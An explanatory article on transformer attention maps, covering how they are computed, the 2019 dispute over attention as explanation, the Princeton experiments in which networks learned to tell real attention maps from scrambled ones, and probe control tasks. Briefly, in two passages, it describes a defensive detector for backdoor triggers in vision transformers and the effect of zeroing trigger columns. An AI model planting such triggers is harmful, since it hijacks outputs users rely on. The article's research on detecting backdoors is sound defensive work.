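# Whether one neural network can learn to read another's attention maps

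## Attention maps and what it means for another network to read them

An attention map is a table of numbers that a transformer computes while it processes an input. Transformers are the neural networks behind current chatbots and many image classifiers. They split each input into tokens (words or word fragments in text, small squares in a picture), and the map records how strongly each token draws on every other. Engineers have looked at these maps since the first transformers to try to see what a network does with its input. More recently, researchers have given the maps to a second network and measured what it can do with them. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) recorded one network's maps and trained another network to tell them from scrambled copies. Whether a network that passes this test has read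 the maps depends on what "reading" means and on what the maps contain.

### How an attention map arises

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the design. Inside the network a vector, that is, a list of numbers, stands for each token. Every layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and each produce one map. A head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices that it acquired in training and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The map depends only on the queries and keys. To settle how strongly token i draws on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. A function by the name of softmax then turns these scores into weights. With all the queries as rows of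 a matrix Q and all the keys as rows of a matrix K, the whole map is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for its row, so every weight is positive and every row sums to 1. Each row shows how one token spreads its attention over the input. Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AtPatch* that each column shows how much weight one token gets from all the others. Dividing by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where training hardly moves the weights.

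A small example with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. Take the sentence "the dog barked loudly" and a head with d = 4. Let the query of "barked" be (2, 1, 0, 1), and let the keys be (0, 0, 1, 0) for "the", (2, 1, 0, 1) for "dog", (1, 0, 2, 0) for "barked" and (0, 1, 1, −1) for "loudly". The dot products come to 0, 6, 2 and 0. Division by √4 = 2 leaves 0, 3, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 20.1, 2.7 and 1, with a total of 24.8, and dividing each by the total gives the row for "barked": 0.04, 0.81, 0.11, 0.04. Suppose the scaled scores are 1, 2, 1, 0 for "the", all 0 for "dog", and 0, 0, 2, 2 for "loudly". The full map is then:

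| Row draws on column | the | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| barked | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| loudly | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The weights in the row for "dog" are all equal because its scores are all equal and each row must sum to 1. Columns don't have to sum to 1. The column under "dog" adds up to 1.65, and the one under "the" to only 0.55.

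Language models that predict the next word must not draw on later words, so they add a mask before the softmax. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) writes this mask as a matrix with minus infinity at every forbidden position, which makes the weights there zero. In the table above, every weight to the right of the diagonal would become zero, and "the", with no word before it, would put its full weight of 1 on itself.

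Each head has its own matrices and so its own map. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with d = 64. The largest language model that Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it produces 672 maps for a single text. The maps often look quite different from one another. In the last layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found a head in which tokens drew almost entirely on themselves (a diagonal line in the map), one in which many later tokens drew on the same earlier phrase (vertical stripes), and one in which the model was copying a phrase (short diagonals).

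### Maps of a picture

Images have no words to use as tokens, so *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts them into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. A 256 × 256 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches therefore gives 65,536/256 = 256 patches, arranged in a 16 by 16 grid.

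The network flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and maps the list to a vector with a learned linear projection. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the sequence. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the picture. The 257 vectors pass through alternating attention layers and feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). Finally, a classification head takes the class token's vector and outputs a category. Each attention head produces a map of 257 × 257, or 66,049, weights.

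One row of an attention map, without its entry for the class token, can be folded into a 16 × 16 heatmap over the image. The full map lists the patches in a single line, so a patch and the one directly below it in the image are 16 rows apart. Farrell and colleagues at Princeton used images that happened to be 256 pixels wide and have 256 patches. They could therefore trim the maps to 256 × 256, stack those from three heads in place of the three colour channels, and feed the result to a network built for photographs.

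### Senders, receivers and probes

The network whose maps the researchers record is the sender, and the network or classifier that receives them is the receiver. In the Princeton design, both started out as image classifiers. The researchers then froze all of the receiver's weights except those in its final block of two linear layers, so that further training could change only that block, and trained it on maps. Starting a new task from what a network learned on an old one is called transfer learning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it in its ordinary form, first training on a very large set of images and then adjusting to a smaller task. Freezing matters for interpretation because if every weight in the receiver could change, researchers could learn little from its success about what the earlier training had contributed.

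A probe is a much simpler receiver. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a frozen network. *LPASS* (2025) applies the idea to language models and gives the example of a probe after each layer that predicts the number of lines in a piece of code. A linear probe only weights its inputs and adds them up, so a good score means that the information is fairly accessible. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the information that a given class of receivers can extract, called usable information, may be much less than the internals contain.

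A receiver's score should be compared with chance, the accuracy it would get by guessing. Chance is 50% with equal numbers of real and scrambled maps, as at Princeton, and 25% with four equally likely answers. When classes are unequal, it is better to compare the score with that of a receiver that always gives the most common answer. If 80 maps in 100 are real, a receiver that calls every map real scores 80%. On a test of 100 balanced maps, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a single result of 55% is weak evidence that a receiver does better than guessing. Scores can also fall below chance. When Dangal and Shakya had language models rank the correct name against three wrong ones, GPT-2 and a smaller related model put the correct name first in only 10 to 17.5% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

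### Three senses of reading

"Reading" a map can mean at least three things, and experiments in this area differ in which of them they test.

A receiver may only have to judge whether a map is real or false, or normal or abnormal. The Princeton test is one example. Another is the detector that Weng and colleagues built to find backdoors, which an attacker plants during training so that any input containing a hidden trigger gets the attacker's chosen output. The detector passes a map averaged over heads through a small convolutional network and an MLP, and gives each column a probability of being abnormal, without needing to identify the picture.

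In decoding, the receiver must recover from the map more specific information about the content or the outcome, such as what the picture showed or whether the sender's answer was correct. The label comes from outside the map, and the receiver is usually a probe.

In other experiments, the receiver uses the map for its own task. For example, one might train a second image classifier to reproduce the first one's maps, then measure how well the second classifies pictures. The receiver is scored only on that task and never has to produce a statement about the map.

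Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. Shuffling the weights within each row of the toy map leaves each row summing to 1 but will probably break up the heavy column under "dog". A receiver that checks only whether some column stands out could then judge many such maps correctly without being able to recover a single word of the sentence. A decoder that relies on the largest weight in each row might predict something real about the sender, such as how often it answers correctly, but it would give the same output for the shuffled map, because shuffling within a row doesn't change its largest weight. Using a map is also separate from both of these abilities. A map may reveal the category of a picture to a probe but be useless to a classifier that already has the picture. It may also improve a second network's training by steering it towards useful regions, even though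 no one has managed to decode anything from it.

### What a map leaves out

All three tasks are limited because the map is only part of what an attention layer computes. It leaves out the value vectors, which the layer multiplies by the weights and sums. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token i as the sum over all j of α(i, j) · f(x_j), where α(i, j) is the weight in the map and f(x_j) is token j's vector after the value matrix and an output matrix have transformed it. A large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example of the opposite case, in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as the maximum weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

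Earlier studies of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, had reported remarkably large attention weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model and measured both the weights and the vectors they multiply. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled and the token contributed little. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). A receiving network given only the weights could not detect that the separator contributed so little.

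Attention maps also leave out the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately and so leave no trace in the same layer's map. The dimensions that Vaswani and colleagues give for the original transformer imply that the feed-forward part of each encoder layer has about twice as many weights as the attention part. The query and key matrices, which alone turn the layer's input into its maps, make up about a sixth of the layer's weights. Each later layer computes its queries and keys from the output of earlier layers, so maps from deep in a network can carry indirect traces of computations that no map shows directly.

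### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued over what attention maps reveal well before anyone gave them to a receiver. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected to the common practice of presenting a heatmap of attention weights as the reason for a model's output. They argued that if the weights were the reason, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. Neither held consistently. For film reviews, the correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance (how much the output moves when a word's input changes slightly) averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they shuffled the weights of one negative review and left everything else in place, the median change in the output was 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that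 kept the output within 0.01, and often found them. In some cases, such as hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the prediction, disturbing the weights did change the output. The main models were BiLSTMs, an older design than transformers. A BiLSTM processes a text word by word in both directions, so each position already mixes in information from the rest of the text. When a simple averaging encoder replaced the BiLSTM, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

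Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that such results do not rule out every explanatory role for attention. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how the field then moved from looking at maps to changing or removing heads and observing the effect. Results in transformers are still mixed. Dangal and Shakya raised the attention weight on punctuation and words such as "of" and "the" by 16 to 24% and found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or a LLaMA model of about a billion parameters. However, they had confirmed the shift only for tokens five positions apart. Weng and colleagues set the attention-map columns of the trigger tokens to zero in 100 successful backdoor attacks on a vision transformer, and only 3 of the attacks still worked. When they zeroed other columns instead, an average of 99.3 still worked.

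That argument is about causes, but a receiver needs only a correlation between the sender's attention maps and its answer. Similarly, people can read a car's speed from the speedometer needle even though the needle does not drive the car. A receiver that decodes the answer from the maps has therefore not shown that the maps produced it.

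## The Princeton test: telling real attention maps from scrambled ones

The Princeton test adapts an experiment that the same laboratory first ran on people. Ziman, Kimmel, Farrell and Graziano published it in 2023 as *Predicting the Attention of Others*, and Gueguen and Lockwood (2023) summarize it in *Social psychology*. Participants watched films in which a bright spot moved around a picture. In some films the spot followed the recorded gaze of an earlier participant. In others the researchers had scrambled the path, run it backwards, mirrored it or laid it over the wrong picture, depending on the experiment. Participants had to tell the natural paths from the altered ones. The researchers also compared natural and altered paths on a blank background. Across eight experiments with 118 people in total, participants could tell the difference in nearly all cases, and they could even distinguish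 the gaze of two different individuals.

Farrell and colleagues applied the scrambled version to networks in a study (also titled *Improving How Agents Cooperate*) posted in November 2024 and last revised in August 2025. Ziman (2025) lists it as a preprint. In the human experiment, scrambling put the spot's recorded locations in random order. A real path and its scrambled copy therefore contained the same locations, so knowing which parts of a picture attract the eye would not have helped participants tell them apart. They needed some idea of how gaze moves from one place to the next, and they must have brought it with them, because they got no feedback on their answers. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the human brain has an implicit predictive model of attention. That model could be simple, though, since a path in random order probably makes longer jumps than a real one.

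Later work at Princeton supports the basic finding. Kimmel (2025), in *Modeling Consciousness Through Attention*, again found that people told real from artificial sequences better than chance, even under degraded visual conditions. Ziman (2025), in *Modeling the Attention of Others*, describes a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with social cognition and attention drove the judgement, and a study of participants with autism, who performed subtly differently from others.

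### Attention schema theory

These experiments grew out of attention schema theory, a theory of the brain that dates from 2011. To control a limb, the brain relies on the body schema, a model of the body that represents where the limb is and predicts how it will move. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) explains that the theory holds that the brain controls its attention in a similar way, using an attention schema, a constantly updated model of what attention is doing now and what it is likely to do next. The schema should also be useful socially, because people mostly react to what they attend to, and anyone who can work out what another person is attending to can predict some of their behaviour. *The attention schema theory*, by Webb and Graziano, gives the example of a tourist who notices a lion watching closely and so has good reason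 to return to the car. Graziano also uses the theory to explain subjective awareness, but the network experiments don't depend on that claim.

Wilterson and Graziano tested the part of the theory about control on a small network that learned a game of catch. A ball fell through a 10 × 10 grid of pixels in ten time steps. Noise made the grid nearly useless as a source of information except inside a 3 × 3 window, the network's spotlight of attention. The network had to keep this window on the ball and move a paddle underneath to catch it. Its attention schema was a second 10 × 10 grid that showed where the window was. The network learned the game with this schema, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched the schema off after training. When they removed it before training, the network learned poorly. The researchers supplied this schema ready-made, whereas the networks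 that Farrell and colleagues used had to learn theirs.

### How a schema network works

The learned version comes from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), which compared five ways of combining attention with a recurrent network, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The agents played cooperative games, such as one in which a team tries to keep randomly moving ghosts out of view. In the arrangement closest to attention schema theory, the recurrent network predicts the result of attention and can also switch parts of it off. This arrangement did best over ten random seeds, though Liu and colleagues call its advantage marginal and the results preliminary.

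Farrell and colleagues adapted this design to still pictures. Each picture enters as 257 tokens, and a transformer block with six heads computes its attention maps in the usual way. For each head, multiplying the map A by the matrix of value vectors V gives AV, the picture with attention applied. A control network has this attention mechanism and final layers that turn its output into a category, with nothing in between to model the attention.

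In a schema network, AV first goes to a recurrent module. Liu and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, which updates its memory h at step t as follows:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ∗ n_t + z_t ∗ h_{t−1}

Here n_t is new content, which the unit computes from the current input and the old memory, and ∗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of z_t lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory the unit keeps. Where an entry is 0.9, the new value is 90% old memory and 10% new content.

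The output of the recurrent module then feeds two sets of layers. One set, the predictive layers, predicts the network's own final attention. In Liu and colleagues' agents, the target is the vector h1 that comes out of the attention mechanism, the prediction is a vector h1′, and the penalty is the squared difference, (h1′ − h1)². Those agents therefore learn to predict the combined result of weights and values, and don't have to reproduce the map entry by entry.

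The decision control layers determine which attention weights are kept. They contain an "activator" and a "suppressor", each of which produces pairs of scores, one for keeping a weight and one for removing it. Gumbel-softmax turns each pair into a yes or a no by adding random noise to both scores and applying a steep softmax, so that one option comes out near 1 and the other near 0. If the scores are 2 for keeping and 0 for removing, keeping wins in about 88% of draws. The steep softmax is used because training works by small adjustments, and its output changes a little when the scores change slightly. A hard yes-or-no choice would usually stay the same, so training couldn't tell how to adjust the scores.

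The network multiplies the activator's output by the suppressor's, so a weight survives only where both are 1. The result is a binary mask M, a table of ones and zeros, and the final attention is

A′ = A ∘ M

where ∘ again means multiplication entry by entry. In the toy sentence "the dog barked loudly", the row for "barked" was 0.04, 0.81, 0.11, 0.04. If the activator gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and the suppressor 0, 1, 1, 1, the mask for this row is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the row becomes 0, 0.81, 0.11, 0. It now sums to 0.92. Liu and colleagues' equations apply the mask to the attention scores and include no later step that rescales them, so the rows of a masked map need not sum to 1. The masked map also contains exact zeros, which softmax by itself does not produce. Farrell and colleagues describe the final attention as a sparser version of the original.

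The network applies A′ to the values and passes the result to its final layers, a small multilayer perceptron, which choose the category. Training combines two losses:

L = 0.95 · L_classification + 0.05 · L_prediction

Reducing the classification loss therefore counts 19 times as much as reducing the prediction loss by the same amount. No term in the formula directly rewards a sparse mask, so the network learns which weights to remove only from how removing them affects classification and self-prediction.

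Liu and colleagues also tested other ways of arranging prediction and masking. In one variant, the schema predicted attention but had no mask. In others, the mask acted on the agent's choice of action or on the output of attention instead of on the attention scores. The two variants that did best were the one described above and one that chose the next action using the predicted attention instead of the actual attention.

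### From photographs to maps

Every network in Experiment 1, sender or receiver, first learned to sort photographs into two categories. The photographs came from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of the large ImageNet collection. The three tasks were telling French horns from cassette players, golf balls from garbage trucks, and, according to the paper, parachutes from benches. "Bench" is probably a mistake for "tench", a freshwater fish, since Imagenette includes tench but not benches. Each network trained on 1,912 images for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the researchers then tested it on 730 images.

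They recorded each sender's attention on those 730 test images and picked three of the six heads at random. They saved the attention scores as the heads had computed them for control senders, and after multiplication by the mask for schema senders. They then stacked the three maps for each picture and trimmed the stack to the format of a colour photograph. A receiver gets each stack as one "map".

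To make the false examples, they randomly permuted each full stack along its last dimension, then trimmed it in the same way. They write that this shuffled the scores within each head's data. Depending on the program, a permutation along one dimension can move whole columns together or reorder each row separately, and the two procedures destroy different kinds of structure. Each sender yielded 1,460 maps, 730 real and 730 scrambled.

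Farrell and colleagues then trained the receiver's two unfrozen layers for 800 epochs on 1,314 maps labelled as real or scrambled, and tested the receiver on the remaining 146, half of which were real. Receivers always classified maps from senders trained on a different image task, so they could not benefit from having trained on the sender's categories. For example, a receiver trained to distinguish golf balls from garbage trucks might get maps from a sender trained to distinguish French horns from cassette players.

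An attention map is an unusual picture for the receiver, which cuts it into squares of 16 × 16 entries as it would a photograph. If the row and column that the researchers trimmed were those of the class token, each square shows the attention from one horizontal strip of the sender's picture to another strip or to itself. The frozen layers then process these squares with weights learned from photographs. In a schema receiver, the frozen layers include the recurrent module and the layers that produce the mask. Only the last two layers can learn to tell real maps from scrambled ones, and they have only the frozen layers' output to work with.

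The comparison with people is loose. Participants in the human experiments judged without feedback, while a receiver went through its 1,314 labelled maps 800 times, or just over a million labelled presentations. The human experiments therefore measured what people already knew, and the network version measured how well a receiver could learn to make the judgement. People also watched a spot move over time, often with the picture behind it, but the receiver gets all the weights at once, without the picture. Farrell and colleagues stress that attention in a transformer is a very different mechanism from attention in the brain.

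### Results of Experiment 1

The sender and receiver could each be a schema network or a control network, which gives four combinations. Farrell and colleagues expected schema receivers to learn the task better, because they had practised predicting their own attention. They also expected maps from schema senders to be easier to judge. For each combination they trained three receivers, one from each image task, and ran the process nine times, so each average in the table is the mean of 27 accuracy scores. Standard errors are in brackets, and guessing would give 50%.

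| | Schema receiver | Control receiver | Gain from the receiver's schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema sender | 80.87% (2.38) | 70.61% (2.37) | 10.3 points |
| Control sender | 54.58% (1.25) | 52.78% (1.21) | 1.8 points |
| Gain from the sender's schema | 26.3 points | 17.8 points | |

When neither network had a schema, the receiver hardly learned the task. On average it judged about 77 of 146 test maps correctly, compared with 73 expected from guessing. The average is 2.3 standard errors above 50%, so there was probably a little for it to detect. This combination is the closest to ordinary practice, since the sender and receiver are both standard vision transformers. Ordinary attention maps may well contain more structure than a receiver with frozen photographic layers can use.

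The sender's schema made by far the largest difference. It raised accuracy by 17.8 points for control receivers and by 26.3 points for schema receivers, each with a standard error of about 2.7 points. A control receiver had no schema and had never been trained to predict attention, yet it classified about 103 of 146 maps from schema senders correctly. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from a change in the senders' maps.

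The receiver's schema had a smaller effect, which depended on the sender. It added 10.3 points (standard error 3.4) with schema senders and 1.8 points (standard error 1.7) with control senders, so the true effect with control senders could easily be zero. In a summary of a March 2025 talk, Ziman wrote that networks with attention-modelling components "excelled at recognizing the attention of other networks". That fairly describes the 80.87% for pairs in which both networks had a schema, but not the 54.58% that schema receivers reached on maps from control networks.

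Farrell and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio of the two is F, and a value far above 1 is unlikely to arise by chance. F was 136.18 for the sender's schema (p = 1.28 × 10⁻²⁰) and 10.17 for the receiver's (p = 0.0018). The researchers calculated afterwards that the test of the receiver's schema had a power of 0.77. The interaction, which measures whether one schema's effect depends on the presence of the other, had an F of 4.99 (p = 0.027). Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.57 for the sender, 0.09 for the receiver and 0.05 for the interaction.

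The table is enough to check the largest of these figures. Scores averaged 75.74% with schema senders and 53.68% with control senders, a difference of 22.06 points. In a balanced design with 27 scores per combination, the variation due to the sender is 27 × 22.06², or about 13,140. The variance within each combination is 27 times its squared standard error, and it averages 96.6 across the four combinations. Dividing 13,140 by 96.6 gives 136, which matches the published value. The calculation treats all 108 scores as independent measurements.

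Individual scores varied a good deal around the averages. Their standard deviation, calculated by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 27, is about 12 points in both combinations with a schema sender. A receiver with a true accuracy of 81% would vary by only about 3 points from one set of 146 maps to another, so some pairs of networks must have done considerably better than others. The scores pool three image tasks and a random choice of heads, and either could explain part of the difference.

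### Experiment 2: transfer from one image task to another

A schema network has more parts than a control network, and perhaps any extra parts would have helped it judge maps. Farrell and colleagues first compared how well the two kinds of network sorted photographs in Experiment 1 and found no significant difference (t = −0.34, p = 0.73). But the networks learned to sort photographs first, with all their weights free to change, and learned to judge maps second, with most weights frozen. A schema might be no help with a first task and still make any second task easier to learn.

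Experiment 2 tested this possibility by replacing the maps with more photographs. After the networks learned one image task, the researchers froze everything except the final layers, as before, and trained the networks on another. For example, a network might start with parachutes and then move on to French horns and cassette players. Schema networks and control networks again performed about equally well (t = −0.74, p = 0.46).

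Farrell and colleagues advise caution about both null results, and their power figures support this. The difference in Experiment 2 was 0.20 standard deviations, and an experiment like this would detect a true difference of that size only about 11% of the time. The t value and effect size together imply about 27 networks in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations 80% of the time. In Experiment 1, the receiver's schema produced a difference of about that size with schema senders (10.3 points, or 0.83 standard deviations). Experiment 2 is therefore reasonable evidence against a general benefit for transfer learning as large as the one seen with maps, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

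Other researchers have reported such benefits with a different kind of schema. According to Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, their module made vision transformers more accurate at classification and quicker to learn. It also helped with transfer to new tasks, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. Dianbo Liu, the first author of the 2023 design, is one of the researchers on this project too, but the two schemas work differently. The newer one operates on the scaled dot products of queries and keys, before the softmax. An encoder compresses them, and the module replaces the compressed version with the closest entries from a codebook, a learned list of standard patterns. A decoder then reconstructs the dot products from those entries, and the network adds the reconstruction to the originals. The training loss is

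L = L_task + λ(L_recon + L_VQ)

where L_recon penalises errors in the reconstruction, L_VQ keeps the encoder's output and the codebook entries close together, and λ sets the weight of both. This module has no binary mask and doesn't remove individual weights. Whether a schema helps with ordinary image tasks may thus depend on its construction. The null results at Princeton apply to one construction, on two-category tasks with fewer than 2,000 training images.

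Farrell and colleagues interpret their two experiments as evidence that an attention schema brings a specific, broadly "social" advantage. They suggest that a network that has learned to predict its own attention can apply some of that learning to the attention of others, which would explain the receiver effect. To explain the larger sender effect, they hypothesise that self-prediction makes a network's attention more regular and so easier for others to judge, and they found a similar pattern when pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. Experiment 2 bears mainly on the explanation of the receiver effect, because it compares how well schema and control networks learn a second image task and never shows a schema network's maps to a receiver.

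## What the Princeton controls rule out and what they leave open

In Experiment 2, schema networks were no better than control networks at learning a second set of photographs, which counts against the idea that a schema makes every second task much easier to learn. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit that appears only with unfamiliar inputs. The frozen layers of every receiver had learned from photographs, so photographs were familiar to them and attention maps were not. Perhaps a schema network's frozen layers pass on more useful features than a control network's from any unfamiliar table of numbers. Researchers could check this by training both kinds of receiver to tell real tables of road distances between towns from shuffled ones.

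Several rival explanations for the larger sender effect start from how Farrell and colleagues prepared the maps. Experiment 2 has no bearing on this effect. Unless a source is named, the objections and calculations below are inferences from the published description of the experiment, not results other researchers have reported.

### What the shuffle destroys

In a 4 × 4 map where every row is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), every token draws mainly on the first, and the columns sum to 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If a program shuffles each row separately, the 0.7 can land in any of four columns in each row, which gives 256 equally likely outcomes. In 24 of them, the large weights land in four different columns and every column sums to 1. In only 4 do they all land in the same column. A receiver could therefore answer "real" whenever a column sums to 2.8. It would correctly label every real map like this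 one and 252 of the 256 possible scrambled ones, without knowing anything else about how attention behaves.

If the program instead applies one shared reordering to all the rows, whole columns move together. The column sums are still 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in some order, so the largest sum no longer distinguishes the real map from the scrambled one. In a quarter of cases the heavy column stays where it was, and the two maps are identical. This shuffle would be detectable in other maps. If each token attends mainly to itself, with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, the diagonal sums to 2.8. A random reordering of four columns leaves one in place on average, which lowers the expected diagonal sum to 1.0.

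A program could also swap whole heads, which leaves each of the three maps intact and changes only its colour channel. One of the six possible orders is the original, so a sixth of the scrambled stacks would be copies of real stacks. Even a perfect receiver could then correctly classify all the real stacks but only five sixths of the scrambled ones, for an overall accuracy of 91.7%.

| Shuffle | What stays the same | A simple statistic that could expose it |
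|---|---|---|
| Each row separately | The values in each row | Largest column sum |
| One shared order for all columns | The values in each row and the set of column sums | Sum of the diagonal, or position of the heaviest column |
| Whole heads swapped | Every map | Which map is in which channel |
| Heads swapped separately at each position | The three values at each position | Row sums |

The paper doesn't make clear which of these shuffles the researchers used. Taken literally, the "last dimension" of a 257 × 257 × 3 stack is the three heads. But Farrell and colleagues write that their shuffle reordered the scores within each head's data, which swapping whole heads would not do. If their program stored the heads first, the last dimension would be the columns, and both the separate and the shared reordering would fit the description. Their public code should show which shuffle they used.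 The individual scores would also help, since receivers that scored consistently above 92% would be hard to reconcile with swapped heads.

The researchers scrambled the maps before trimming them from 257 tokens to 256, which may have given the receiver another clue. Trimming always removes the same column from a real map, but it removes a random column from a scrambled one. In the toy map, if the first token is the class token, trimming removes its row and column. The real map keeps three rows of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which add up to 0.9. If the shared reordering has moved the heavy column elsewhere, each remaining row keeps its 0.7 and two weights of 0.1, and the total is 2.7. A receiver could then recognise the false map by its larger total. With 257 tokens, the difference would be large only if the class token received far more than an average share of the weight. Trimming before scrambling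 would remove the problem.

These clues alone don't explain the results. As far as the paper describes it, the control senders' maps went through the same scrambling and trimming, and both kinds of receiver stayed below 55% on them. To explain the results, the clues would have to be much stronger in the schema senders' maps, and the mask could have that effect.

### Zeros in the maps of schema senders

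Only the schema senders' saved maps had passed through the binary mask. The two sets of maps therefore differed in sparsity (the share of entries that are zero) as well as in whether the sender had learned to predict its attention.

The arrangement of the zeros could reveal a scrambled map, but their number would not, because shuffling does not change it. Suppose a mask removes the last two columns of the toy map, so that every row becomes (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0) and the real map has two empty columns. There are six ways to place two zeros in a row of four, so if each row is shuffled separately, the zeros line up in all four rows only one time in 216. If every row is reordered the same way, the map still has two empty columns, but five times out of six at least one of them is in a new place.

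The clue would be strongest if a sender's mask changed little from one picture to the next. Real maps from that sender would then have zeros in the usual places, and scrambled maps would not. A receiver could learn those places from a fraction of its 1,314 training maps, without knowing anything about how the sender distributes its attention over a picture.

This objection competes with Farrell and colleagues' preferred explanation, that self-prediction makes attention more regular, but both could be partly right. A mask that hardly varies makes the final attention easier to predict, so the prediction loss may favour such a mask. Self-prediction would then have made the maps easier to judge, but receivers would have been recognising a fixed pattern of zeros. The pattern could also arise without self-prediction, since the classification loss alone can train a mask.

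A different shuffle would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could leave every zero where it is and shuffle only the nonzero weights within each row. In the toy example, (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0) could become (0.1, 0.7, 0, 0) but never (0, 0.7, 0, 0.1). If receivers still recognised the real maps of schema senders, they would have to be using something besides the positions of the zeros.

### Control tasks and selectivity

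Research on probes has faced a similar problem for longer. A probe may do well because the network's internals contain the property in question, or because the probe has learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTM layers. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags. If "dog" got the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

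They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. When the researchers cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real task barely changed and selectivity rose to 16.6. Selectivity can also rank a model's layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer relied more on recognising the word itself.

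Control tasks remain common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, presents them as a baseline for probes and treats low selectivity as inconclusive. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in them. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Random labels have no linguistic meaning, but a representation may still contain the information needed to look them up, because a word's vector usually identifies the word.

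The method needs some adaptation for the Princeton test because words recur and photographs do not. The simplest version follows *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which shuffled the labels at random, retrained the probe, and averaged over ten repetitions. A receiver trained on shuffled labels for 1,314 maps might memorise every one but would still score about 50% on 146 new maps. Selectivity would then equal the margin over chance, which was about 31 points when both networks had a schema and about 3 points when neither did. Testing on new maps therefore already rules out the possibility that receivers scored 80.87% merely by memorising individual maps.

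A second control task would check how the researchers divided the maps into training and test sets. Farrell and colleagues do not report whether they kept the real and scrambled maps of each photograph in the same set. If they divided the 1,460 maps without regard to these pairs, about nine in ten test maps had their counterpart in the training set. This leak would probably lower the scores, because a receiver that recognised a test map from its counterpart, for instance by its values, would associate it with the wrong label. To measure such recognition, researchers could give both maps of each photograph the same random label. Accuracy above 50% would show that receivers could match a map with its counterpart.

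Controls can also test whether a probe relies on a specific clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers insert it elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The probes beat this second control in all 50 cases. Their area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for a LLaMA model and 0.263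 for a Qwen model. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

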